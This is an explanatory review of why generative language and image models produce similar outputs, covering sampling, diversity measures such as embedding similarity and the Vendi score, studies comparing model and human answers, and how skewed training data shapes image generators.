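# Why Generative Models Produce Similar Outputs: Training Data, Model Design and Prompts

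## What does it mean for a model's outputs to be alike?

Generative models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of existing material to produce text, images, code or sound in response to a request, called a prompt. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text, including code for web pages, and image generators turn written descriptions into pictures. When many people give one of these models the same open-ended prompt, the results often resemble one another, with the same metaphor, plot or page layout.

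Output homogenisation means that a set of model outputs varies less than a stated comparison set, such as human work, the training data or an earlier model. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that responses can only be homogeneous relative to some reference, so a similarity score without one measures very little. Much of the disagreement in this field arises because people use different references.

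### How a model produces an output

Given a prompt $x$, a generative model assigns a probability $p(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$, and each output a user sees is one draw from that distribution. Suppose that, for the request "write a metaphor about time", a model puts 80% of its probability on rivers, 10% on weavers and the remainder on hundreds of rarer comparisons. If ten users make the request, about eight will get a river. The model can produce a comparison that has a probability of 1%, but the chance of it appearing in those ten answers is less than one in ten. Mode collapse means that one or a few of many valid outputs have most of the probability, as rivers do here.

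Language models build their text from tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. As Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, set out, a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

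Here $x$ is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before each draw. Early draws strongly affect later ones. For example, once the text reads "Time is a river", nearly every likely continuation is about water.

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. In the first, a base model learns only to predict its data. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to make the tokens that came next in the data more probable. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It can include supervised fine-tuning on example pairs of instruction and answer, preference optimisation towards answers that people or other models judged better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs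 that score well. For example, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the base model of Olmo 3, an open model, learned from about 6 trillion tokens. The version that reasons before answering was then trained on some 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, about 200,000 preference pairs, and roughly 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

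Many image generators work by diffusion. In training, a network learns to estimate the random noise added to pictures. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, each guided by the prompt. The same prompt therefore gives a different picture when the starting noise is different.

### Four comparisons

The simplest test is to give one model the same prompt many times. Similarity among its answers is within-model repetition, while similarity among different models' answers to the same prompt is between-model similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) made these two ideas central to the debate, calling them intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity. A researcher can also measure how varied one model's answers are across many different prompts, or compare any of these sets of answers with the training data or human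 work.

These comparisons can give opposite verdicts on the same model. Take a model that designs web pages and has exactly one bakery page and exactly one law-firm page to offer. Its output across prompts is varied, since bakeries and law firms get different pages, but every bakery gets the same one. Another model might shuffle five layouts at random whatever the client's business. It would look more varied on a single prompt and would still fill the web with five layouts. Xie and Xie express the relation as a sum of variances, for a numerical output $Y$ and a context $c$ supplied by the prompt:

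$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid c]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid c)]$$

The left-hand side is the variety of the whole collection. On the right, the variance of the conditional expectation is the variation between contexts, and the expectation of the conditional variance is the average variation within a context. The one-page-per-trade model has high variance between contexts and none within them, while the five-layout model has the reverse.

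Xie and Xie also compared ChatGPT's outputs with real data by asking it to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans in a long-running survey. When the prompt gave only age, race and gender, the predictions varied far less than the real incomes did, because everyone with the same characteristics received much the same figure. Adding occupation, and then past income, made the predictions more varied, though they still tended towards the average.

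A model can also repeat itself without resembling other models. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, each is repetitive, but their comparisons are different. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, which compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of content and form. Each newer model's outputs were more alike on most of the measures that changed, and less like those of other models.

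Comparing models with people needs particular care because nobody can resample a person. Someone asked for a second metaphor will remember the first. Researchers therefore tend to compare repeated runs of one model with answers from several people, which confuses whether models vary less than humans with whether one source varies less than many. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) raises this objection to earlier work that compared two runs of one model with two different people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) made both kinds of comparison on the same prompts. The gap in similarity between models and humans was 0.200 when a single model was resampled and 0.093 when different models were compared with different people, so the fairer comparison removed about half of the apparent gap.

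A model's outputs can also be compared with its training data. A model can reproduce every category in the data and still produce less varied outputs than the data contain. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) reports this result for some generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, using a labelled dataset.

### Measuring likeness

The most common measure starts by turning each output into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts or images with similar content get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two such lists, $\cos(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_j)$, is the embedding similarity of the two outputs, and a higher value means that they are more alike. For a set of $n$ outputs, researchers average over all pairs:

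$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_j)$$

It is hard to know what counts as a high similarity score because answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a length, which raise the score even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect with a widely used embedding model. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore far above the median for unrelated prompts but typical of answers that express different ideas on one topic. The second comparison uses a matched baseline, which is the similarity expected among answers to the same prompt that express different ideas or come from different people.

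Another approach is to count distinct answers, which requires a rule for when two answers are the same. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. They trained a classifier on human judgments of whether two answers differ, and it agreed with people on 79% of held-out pairs, so the counts contain some error.

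A plain count ignores how common each answer is. The effective number, which comes from ecology, takes the share $p_i$ of each distinct idea and computes the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers, nine with the same idea and one with a different idea. The shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is $0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325$, and the effective number of ideas is $e^{0.325} \approx 1.38$. The set contains two ideas but is only a little more varied than a set with one. If the answers were split five and five, the effective number would be exactly 2.

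Schaeffer and colleagues recommend reading the effective number together with the share of the most common idea, because very different sets can have the same effective number. Two ideas at 50% each have an effective number of 2, and one idea at 85% with six others at 2.5% each has an effective number of about 2. Two users would get different ideas half the time from the first set, but would usually get the same idea from the second.

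Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score extends the effective number to outputs that nobody has sorted by idea. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between every pair of outputs, and $n$ the number of outputs. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ measure how much of the set lies along each independent direction of variation, and the score is the exponential of their entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i)$. When outputs with the same idea have similarity 1 and all others have similarity 0, the score equals the effective number, so the nine-to-one example again gives 1.38.

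Embeddings rarely give similarities of 0, though. The table below has worked examples for three sets of ten answers, using a similarity of 1 for pairs that share an idea and 0.7 for pairs that do not.

| Ten answers | Distinct answers | Effective number | Mean pairwise similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine share one idea, one differs | 2 | 1.38 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Five share one idea, five another | 2 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.53 |
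| Ten different ideas | 10 | 10.00 | 0.70 | 3.24 |

Ten different ideas get a Vendi score of just over 3, so a score of 3 computed with an embedding model does not mean there are three ideas. The mean similarity falls only from 0.94 with near-total repetition to 0.70 with none. It also becomes less sensitive as variety grows, which is one reason Friedman and Dieng prefer their Vendi score.

Diversity has several components. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). A count of distinct answers captures only variety, the effective number adds balance, and the Vendi score also responds to disparity. They tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets in which they changed one component at a time, and several did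 better on all three than the popular average of pairwise distances. This is a good reason to look at more than the average, although the datasets held 10,000 items each and the ranking may not hold for ten answers to one prompt.

### Different words, same idea

Lexical diversity is the variety of the wording itself. One simple version breaks each text into overlapping runs of four characters and checks how many runs two texts share. Another counts the distinct runs of words, or n-grams, in a set of answers. Longer answers contain more distinct n-grams by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues use a version that corrects for length. It divides the number of distinct n-grams $U$ by the number to expect from $T$ random draws out of a vocabulary of size $V$:

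$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

Lexical measures capture little about ideas. Karouzos and colleagues asked the Olmo 3 base model and its reasoning version to write stories, sixteen for each prompt. Lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while semantic diversity (one minus the mean pairwise embedding similarity) fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone skimming the sixteen stories would see varied vocabulary and might take a while to notice how similar the stories were.

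Embedding similarity also matches human judgement imperfectly. Qiu and colleagues had annotators rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated only moderately with the ratings of meaning (0.417, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking), and its correlation with the ratings of form (0.140) was too weak to distinguish from chance. The annotators gave one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.852 only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. Matching the responses sentence by sentence produced a stronger correlation with the ratings of meaning (0.606). None of these measures is conclusive alone, so a claim of homogenisation is more convincing when an embedding measure and a count of ideas both support it.

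### When sameness is wanted

Whether similar outputs are a problem depends on the request. Everyone who asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer, but if a hundred restaurants ask for a home page, identical pages hurt all of them, since each wants to stand out. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types according to what variation is useful. For questions with a single correct answer, no variation is useful. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, and a request to roll an imaginary die calls for a random one. In a mathematics problem, the result should stay fixed while the method may vary. Requests for a room design, a riddle or a gift idea are among the most open, and responses to them should differ in strategy, creative elements or point of view, not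 just in wording.

The type of task therefore also determines what to measure. Jain and colleagues asked people whether pairs of responses differed in a meaningful way, and compared their judgments with several automatic measures. Judgments by language models that were told what counts as a difference for each type of task had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human judgments, compared with 0.78 for embeddings and 0.63 for vocabulary. The study was small (22 annotators and 105 pairs), but its result fits the other evidence that general-purpose scores miss part of what people care about.

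A large share of people's requests are open-ended. Jiang and colleagues filtered a collection of real conversations with GPT-4 and got 26,070 queries that allow many good answers and 8,817 that do not.

Some variety is useful even when only one answer is correct. A common way to improve reliability is to sample several solutions and take the majority answer, which helps only if the solutions do not all fail together. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each got about 49% of a set of algebra problems right. The one whose correct solutions were twice as diverse gained 15% from majority voting, and the other gained 7%. But a drop in variety can also mean that a model makes fewer mistakes, since wrong answers differ from one another in many ways. For tasks with checkable answers, a fair test measures diversity among the correct outputs only.

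### Where the sameness could come from

Every stage of making and using a model may contribute to similar outputs. Some phrases, images and layouts may already be far more common than others in the training data. The training objective rewards a base model for matching those frequencies, and a model with a finite number of parameters may smooth away rare cases. In post-training, the example answers may come from only a few sources, and the judges behind preference optimisation may favour familiar text when quality is otherwise equal, which is called typicality bias. Reinforcement learning may concentrate probability on outputs that already earn the reward. Some developers also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another or compresses a slow image generator into one that needs few steps.

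A prompt may leave so much open that the model gives the most common answer, or it may itself suggest a particular style. Sampling settings then determine how often the model picks less likely tokens, and image generators usually add guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. Separately built models may produce similar outputs because they share data or methods, or because they were distilled from the same source. Outputs that people publish can also end up in the training data of later models, starting the cycle again.

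## How alike are the outputs of current language models?

The central measurements in this debate come from Jiang and colleagues, who called the pattern they found an "Artificial Hivemind". They chose 100 open-ended queries from their collection of real conversations, including requests for a metaphor, a motto and a product description, and people checked that each query allowed many good answers. In the main part of the study, 25 models answered every query 50 times. The study used a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and top-p sampling, which restricted each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

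Each model answered each query 50 times. The average embedding similarity across all pairs of these answers was above 0.8 for 79% of the 2,500 model-query combinations and above 0.9 for about 44%.

Answers from different models were somewhat less alike. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was highest for DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Some answers shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave an identical motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", but a match between models from one developer is less surprising than a match between rivals.

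Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each query and selected the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. If each model had its own kind of answer, all 50 would come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that they would come from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable. Eight is far from both extremes, and neither team measured how many writers the 50 answers would come from in a varied group.

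### One dominant metaphor and a long tail

The study's main illustration plots the answers to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues compressed each answer's embedding to two numbers and plotted it as a point. The points formed a large region around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". An earlier version of the paper described "just two primary clusters", while the current one refers more cautiously to two prominent regions of the plot.

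Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that such a plot is a poor guide. Two dimensions kept only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, so different groups could easily overlap. They then ran several clustering methods on less heavily compressed embeddings and found between 4 and 52 groups, depending on the method and the topic, but never just two. The range is so wide that the number of groups means little in itself.

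A language model, Claude Fable 5, labelled what each of the 750 new answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by 33 rarer comparisons. These shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in those answers. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86.

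The original data are even more concentrated and contain no second cluster. Jiang and colleagues shared the answers of 43 of their models, and 90.2% of these answers mentioned a river. Thieves came next with 4.5%, followed by weaving with 3.3%.

The typical model gave less varied answers about time than about any of the eleven other topics that Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen in advance, which included love, silence, the Internet and food. Across the topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.34. This is still little variety for 750 answers, but much more than the example of time suggests.

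### What does a similarity of 0.8 mean?

Jiang and colleagues compare their scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which was always between 0.1 and 0.2. A score of 0.8 is far above that range but much closer to the median of about 0.7 for different ideas on the same prompt. In the current version of the paper, they acknowledge that the unrelated pairs only give a sense of scale and are not a matched baseline.

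Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from the original study's answers, using only pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. They identified these pairs by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model read the text. The table compares these pairs with all pairs of answers the same model gave to the same prompt.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
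|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to clustering | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs from one model, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |

More than half of the pairs with different ideas pass a threshold of 0.7, so passing it is almost no evidence of repetition. A threshold of 0.8 is better, but a fifth to a third of these pairs still pass it. There is still an effect, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. This difference is probably a slight underestimate, because the bottom row comes from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety.

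An average similarity of 0.8 could come from a model that has a few ideas as well as from one that has a single stock answer. Suppose that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they share an idea and 0.7 if they do not. If a model chooses equally among three ideas, a third of pairs will share an idea, so the average similarity will be $\frac{1}{3} \times 1 + \frac{2}{3} \times 0.7 = 0.8$. Answers with the same idea actually differ in wording and score less than 1. If they score 0.9, an average of 0.8 corresponds to two equally common ideas. Averages above 0.9 are harder to explain this way, because at least two-thirds of pairs would have to share an idea even if such pairs scored 1. The 44% of averages in that range are therefore stronger evidence of repetition than the more familiar 79%, although the baseline is higher for some prompts than for others.

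This baseline has a weakness because models wrote all the answers in it. If models share a style that makes even their different ideas sound alike, the baseline is too high and hides some of the homogenisation. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no sign of this effect across unrelated prompts, where two answers from one model were about as similar as two from different models (0.111 and 0.109). Testing for it within a topic requires human answers. The researchers tried to collect some through a crowdsourcing service, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left them out.

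*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) compared 51,240 stories by five models on 213 features of plot, character and narration. Stories that different models wrote for the same prompt were about 41% closer than stories for similar but different prompts. This baseline includes no human writing. Two people would also write more similar stories from the same prompt than from different ones, so the 41% figure combines the effect of the prompt with any tendencies the models share.

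### Counting answers instead

Questions with one-word answers avoid the problems of embeddings, because a program can check whether two words match. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The models span five years of releases, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

"Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. The most varied category was virtues, where "honesty" led with 23%. When the request was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Answers other than the most common one also tended to be alike. For example, 91% of the condiments that were not ketchup were mustard.

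The models agree even when they aren't asked for a single word. When Parikh repeated the questions without that requirement, oak still came first in 95% of the replies. The favourite did change in some categories of names, such as painters, where Vincent van Gogh replaced Picasso.

People also have favourites. Parikh compared the models' answers with published records of what people name in 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. The most typical tree is an obvious answer when asked to name one, so a share of 95% is probably near the highest to expect from open-ended prompts.

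Word association tests give a similar result. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), people between them gave an average of 38.4 different first responses to each word. A Mistral model gave 14.5, a Llama model 6.8 and a Qwen model 1.4. This again compares many people with a single model sampled repeatedly.

### Comparisons with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) more fairly compared different models with different people. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models, and based their main results on seven models from different developers. In the first test, participants list unusual uses for a common object such as a fork. In the second, they write a chain of up to 20 words, each following from the one before. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. For each test, Wenger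 and Kenett computed the average distance between two participants' answers, where distance is one minus the embedding similarity.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On every test, the models' answers were more similar to one another than people's were. Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, as measured by the distance between the answer and the prompt (0.711 for models and 0.696 for people on the unusual uses test), so a reader would not notice the similarity from a single list.

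Models may phrase their answers in similar ways, which could make their ideas look more alike than they are. To test for this, Wenger and Kenett repeated the analysis with one-word answers only (second row of the table), and the gap shrank from 0.279 to 0.142. Similar phrasing may therefore explain up to half of the original difference on this test, but a clear difference in content remains. The models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

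A similarity score for a whole story mixes plot with setting and style, so stories need a different approach. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) used 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write short stories based on a premise. Each prompt had two human stories and two by each of ten models. Judges read a reference story and two candidates, then picked the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference.

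When human judges compared a model's story with one by another model and one by a person, they picked the other model's story as the closer match 91% of the time. This shows that models' stories resemble one another more than they resemble people's, but human stories could still be just as alike among themselves. To test this, judges compared a human story with another human story and a model's story. If human stories formed a group of their own, judges would usually pick the other human story. They picked the model's story in 73% of cases, although there were only 11 such trios.

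D K and Hatzel then automated the judgments with a method that agreed with the human judges 82% of the time, and applied it to 53,240 trios. A human story was closer to the other human story in only 30.8% of cases. For most of the larger models, a story was closer to the other story by the same model in 80% to 90% of cases.

A person's story usually resembles a model's story more than another person's. D K and Hatzel suggest that this is because large models write something close to an average human story. Varied human stories would then usually be closer to the model's story than to each other, just as points scattered around a centre are usually nearer to the centre than to each other. The results for the smallest models they tested fit this explanation. Those models wrote stories altogether unlike human ones, and human stories were no closer to the models' stories than to each other.

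*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) provides the kind of human answers that the Hivemind study lacked, in this case metaphors. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors, and three models then did the same tasks in the role of each participant, prompted with details such as age, education and first language. Every set of model metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the one by people who had taken ideas from an AI. The most varied metaphors from a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of those by people who worked without AI.

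### Similar meaning, different form

These studies mostly compare what outputs mean. Qiu and colleagues also compared their form, using 18 models that each gave at least 30 answers to 279 prompts. To put their 25 measures on one scale, they computed a normalised similarity between models:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same prompt, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between answers from two different models to the same prompt, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. $N$ is 1 when answers from different models are as close to each other as answers from the same model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random answers.

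| Measure | Normalised similarity between models |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding similarity) | 0.905 |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.700 |
| Length | 0.433 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.242 |
| Stock openings | 0.115 |
| Stock closings | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. A regular user may well be able to tell two assistants apart by their greetings, headers and response length, yet get much the same advice from both.

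The figure of 0.905 needs careful interpretation, however, because random answers usually respond to different prompts. This makes $D_{\text{random}}$ very large for embeddings (0.895), which pushes $N$ towards 1. The raw distances are 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models, so answers from two models are about 74% further apart than two answers from one model. Asking a second model therefore adds some variety.

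Whether models are becoming more alike also depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses test, the average embedding distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the Hivemind queries, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Qiu and colleagues also found that the embedding distance between models fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, which corresponds better to human ratings of meaning, the distance rose by 9.6%. Newer models may discuss the same general topics but make different specific points about them.

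The one-word answers in Parikh's study do not show a general trend either. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the common answers over successive releases, while the newest generation of Claude moved away from them. The evidence that models are becoming more similar is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they are similar now.

### How large is the effect?

Davey and colleagues come closest to a direct answer, because they used the Hivemind study's embedding model and had human responses to the same prompts. Across 390 prompts in 13 languages, the average similarity was 0.857 for two answers by the same model, 0.750 for answers by two different models, and 0.657 for answers by two people. The difference of 0.093 between different models and people is about a third of the distance between a typical pair of answers with different ideas (0.7) and a pair of identical answers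 (1).

In 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than people's answers were. The exceptions all involved very small models whose text in other languages was often incoherent. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. The models wrote about four times as much as people did, but length does not explain the repetition within models, since cutting every response to 500 characters hardly changed the gap.

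The exact size of these gaps is less certain. The larger one, for repeated answers from one model, falls from 0.200 to 0.143 when a different embedding model is used. It also varies by language, from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian, and tends to be larger in languages that a model handles well.

Which gap matters depends on how people use the models. Davey and colleagues defend the larger one, arguing that people normally hear from many others but often consult the same model. If a class brainstorms with one assistant, the relevant comparison is between that assistant's repeated answers and the answers the students would have given on their own. If the students use different assistants, the smaller gap is more relevant.

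That study had only about three human answers per prompt, and all 23 of its models have publicly available weights, so the figures may differ for the leading commercial assistants. Parikh's census doesn't suggest that these assistants are more varied. In the average category, the top answer's share was 64% among 87 models from major labs and other commercial developers, compared with 56% among the small, search-based and community-tuned models.

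## Does concentrated training data make outputs concentrated?

Concentrated training data makes outputs concentrated, at least for image generators, where researchers can compare the two directly. If most bowls in the training pictures are ceramic, most generated bowls are too. But a model that matched the distribution of its data exactly would produce outputs as varied as the data. Concentrated data can therefore explain why one answer dominates, but not why outputs vary less than the data.

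### What the training sets contain

Most of the evidence concerns images, because developers of language models rarely disclose their training data. Public image collections come largely from web crawls, in which software visits web pages and stores their contents. LAION-400M, for example, contains 400 million captioned pictures from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The dataset's makers kept only pictures that suited their captions, then removed duplicates and low-quality entries, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports that early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, learned from the 2.3 billion English-captioned pictures in LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M. Version 1.5 then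 had extra training on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of higher-quality pictures.

A few countries dominate large image datasets. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) takes English captions for 20 everyday things, such as houses and flags, from three large datasets and traces them to countries. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the samples, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlates strongly with its GDP (0.82). Language accounts for part of the skew. Images with captions in four other languages come mostly from countries where people speak those languages, so a developer who keeps only English captions is also selecting images by country.

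The people in the pictures are unevenly distributed too. Girrbach and colleagues ran detection software over LAION-400M and labelled nearly 200 million people by their appearance. About 42% looked male and 35% female, and the software could not classify the rest. White people made up about 28%, four times the share of the next largest group, while more than half gave no clear sign of race or ethnicity. Typical subjects also differed by group: they included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, markets and food for Southeast Asian people, and ageing, pregnancy and flowers for White people. The labels for race are uncertain, but the software agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

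Duplicates and filters can change the proportions of the data before training begins. A picture that appears a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of a picture that appears once. If 60% of the web's pictures captioned "modern house" show glass boxes, and a filter for attractive pictures discards half of the other houses but none of the glass boxes, the share of glass boxes in the training set rises to 75%. A model that reproduced this share would match its training data but be less varied than the web. The size of this effect in practice is hard to estimate, because audits of already filtered collections cannot separate the filters' effect from the web's own skew.

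### A perfect copy keeps the proportions

Training pushes a model towards the proportions in its data. For a prompt $x$, let $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ be the share of each output $y$ in the data and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model assigns to it. The usual training objective for a base language model is to minimise the loss

$$L = -\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\,\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

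The loss is smallest when the model's distribution matches that of the training data. If 60% of the examples are glass boxes and 40% are something else, a model that assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.673. A model that assigns 90% to glass boxes has a loss of 0.984, so exaggerating the majority raises the loss. Diffusion models learn to remove noise instead, but one that learned perfectly would also reproduce the data's proportions.

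A model that reproduces the proportions in its training data can still produce a lot of repetition. If 95% of the modern houses in the data were glass boxes, nearly everyone who asked for a modern house would get one, but the outputs would be no less varied than the data.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained diffusion models on celebrity portraits and, separately, on photographs of clothes, then generated pictures with no prompt and no guidance. The same classifier labelled 10,000 generated pictures and real pictures that the models had not seen. For clear-cut attributes, the frequency in generated pictures differed from the frequency in real ones by an average of only 0.71 percentage points for the portraits and 0.98 for the clothes. If 20% of real portraits had such an attribute, about 19% to 21%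 of generated portraits would typically have it.

Attributes that lie on a spectrum differed more, by at least 3.25 points for portraits and 4.73 for clothes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to the classifier. When many pictures lie close to its cut-off, a slight change in appearance changes how many of them are labelled. The experiment is good evidence for proportional copying, but it tested only one attribute at a time. A model could generate glasses and beards at the right rates and still produce fewer combinations of features than the data contain.

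Imperfect learning can add some narrowing. In the same study, a smaller diffusion model made pictures of only slightly lower quality than the large one, but their proportions were much further from those in the data. Rare cases seem especially vulnerable. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how strongly visual concepts appear in natural and generated pictures. Across four generators, errors tended to be small for common concepts and larger for rare ones, especially those the generators underproduced. If a model fails to learn rare houses, their share of the probability must go to other houses, and common types will probably gain the most. The link between rarity and error is only a correlation, however, and does not show how much variety the generators lose overall.

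### How closely do outputs follow the data?

Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, made a direct comparison using an image generator trained only on CC12M, a public collection of about 12 million captioned pictures. They gave it prompts about 30 everyday things without specifying details such as colour or material, for example "A table in a living room". Another model scored how well each picture matched descriptions such as "a wooden table" or "a glass table". For each attribute $a$, the measure of dominance was its average score minus the average score of the alternatives:

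$$S(a) = \bar{s}(a) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{a' \neq a} \bar{s}(a')$$

Here $k$ is the number of attributes of that type, such as the number of materials. Teotia and colleagues computed the same measure for the training pictures, and it had a correlation of 0.85 with the measure for the outputs.

This correlation shows that the generator tends to favour what is common in its data, but not that its outputs are as varied as the data. If a generator turned every 60% majority into 80% and every 70% majority into 90%, its outputs would be much less varied than the data, but the correlation would still be very high. There were also exceptions to the tendency. For example, flying birds were fairly common in the training pictures, but a prompt that mentioned only a bird rarely produced a flying one. Teotia and colleagues conclude that adding more examples may not be enough in such cases.

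Girrbach and colleagues found a similar relation for gender across more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each category, they calculated the share of women in LAION-400M pictures whose captions contained the word, then generated pictures of the category with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit based on the LAION-400M share explained 63% to 64% of the variation in the generated share. For several versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, the figure was roughly 60% to 70%.

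More flexible curves explained only one to three percentage points more. The remaining third may come from indirect associations between words, from training or from sampling. The data also didn't match exactly, because the generators were trained on other LAION collections. Nobody in these studies changed the data and retrained the models, which would be a stronger test of cause and effect.

Geographic defaults are harder to trace to the training data. *Where Do Images Come From?* reports that an early Stable Diffusion model made realistic pictures of named countries but showed far less variety than real photographs do. A shortage of training pictures may be only part of the reason, because countries with more pictures in the data did not necessarily have more varied ones.

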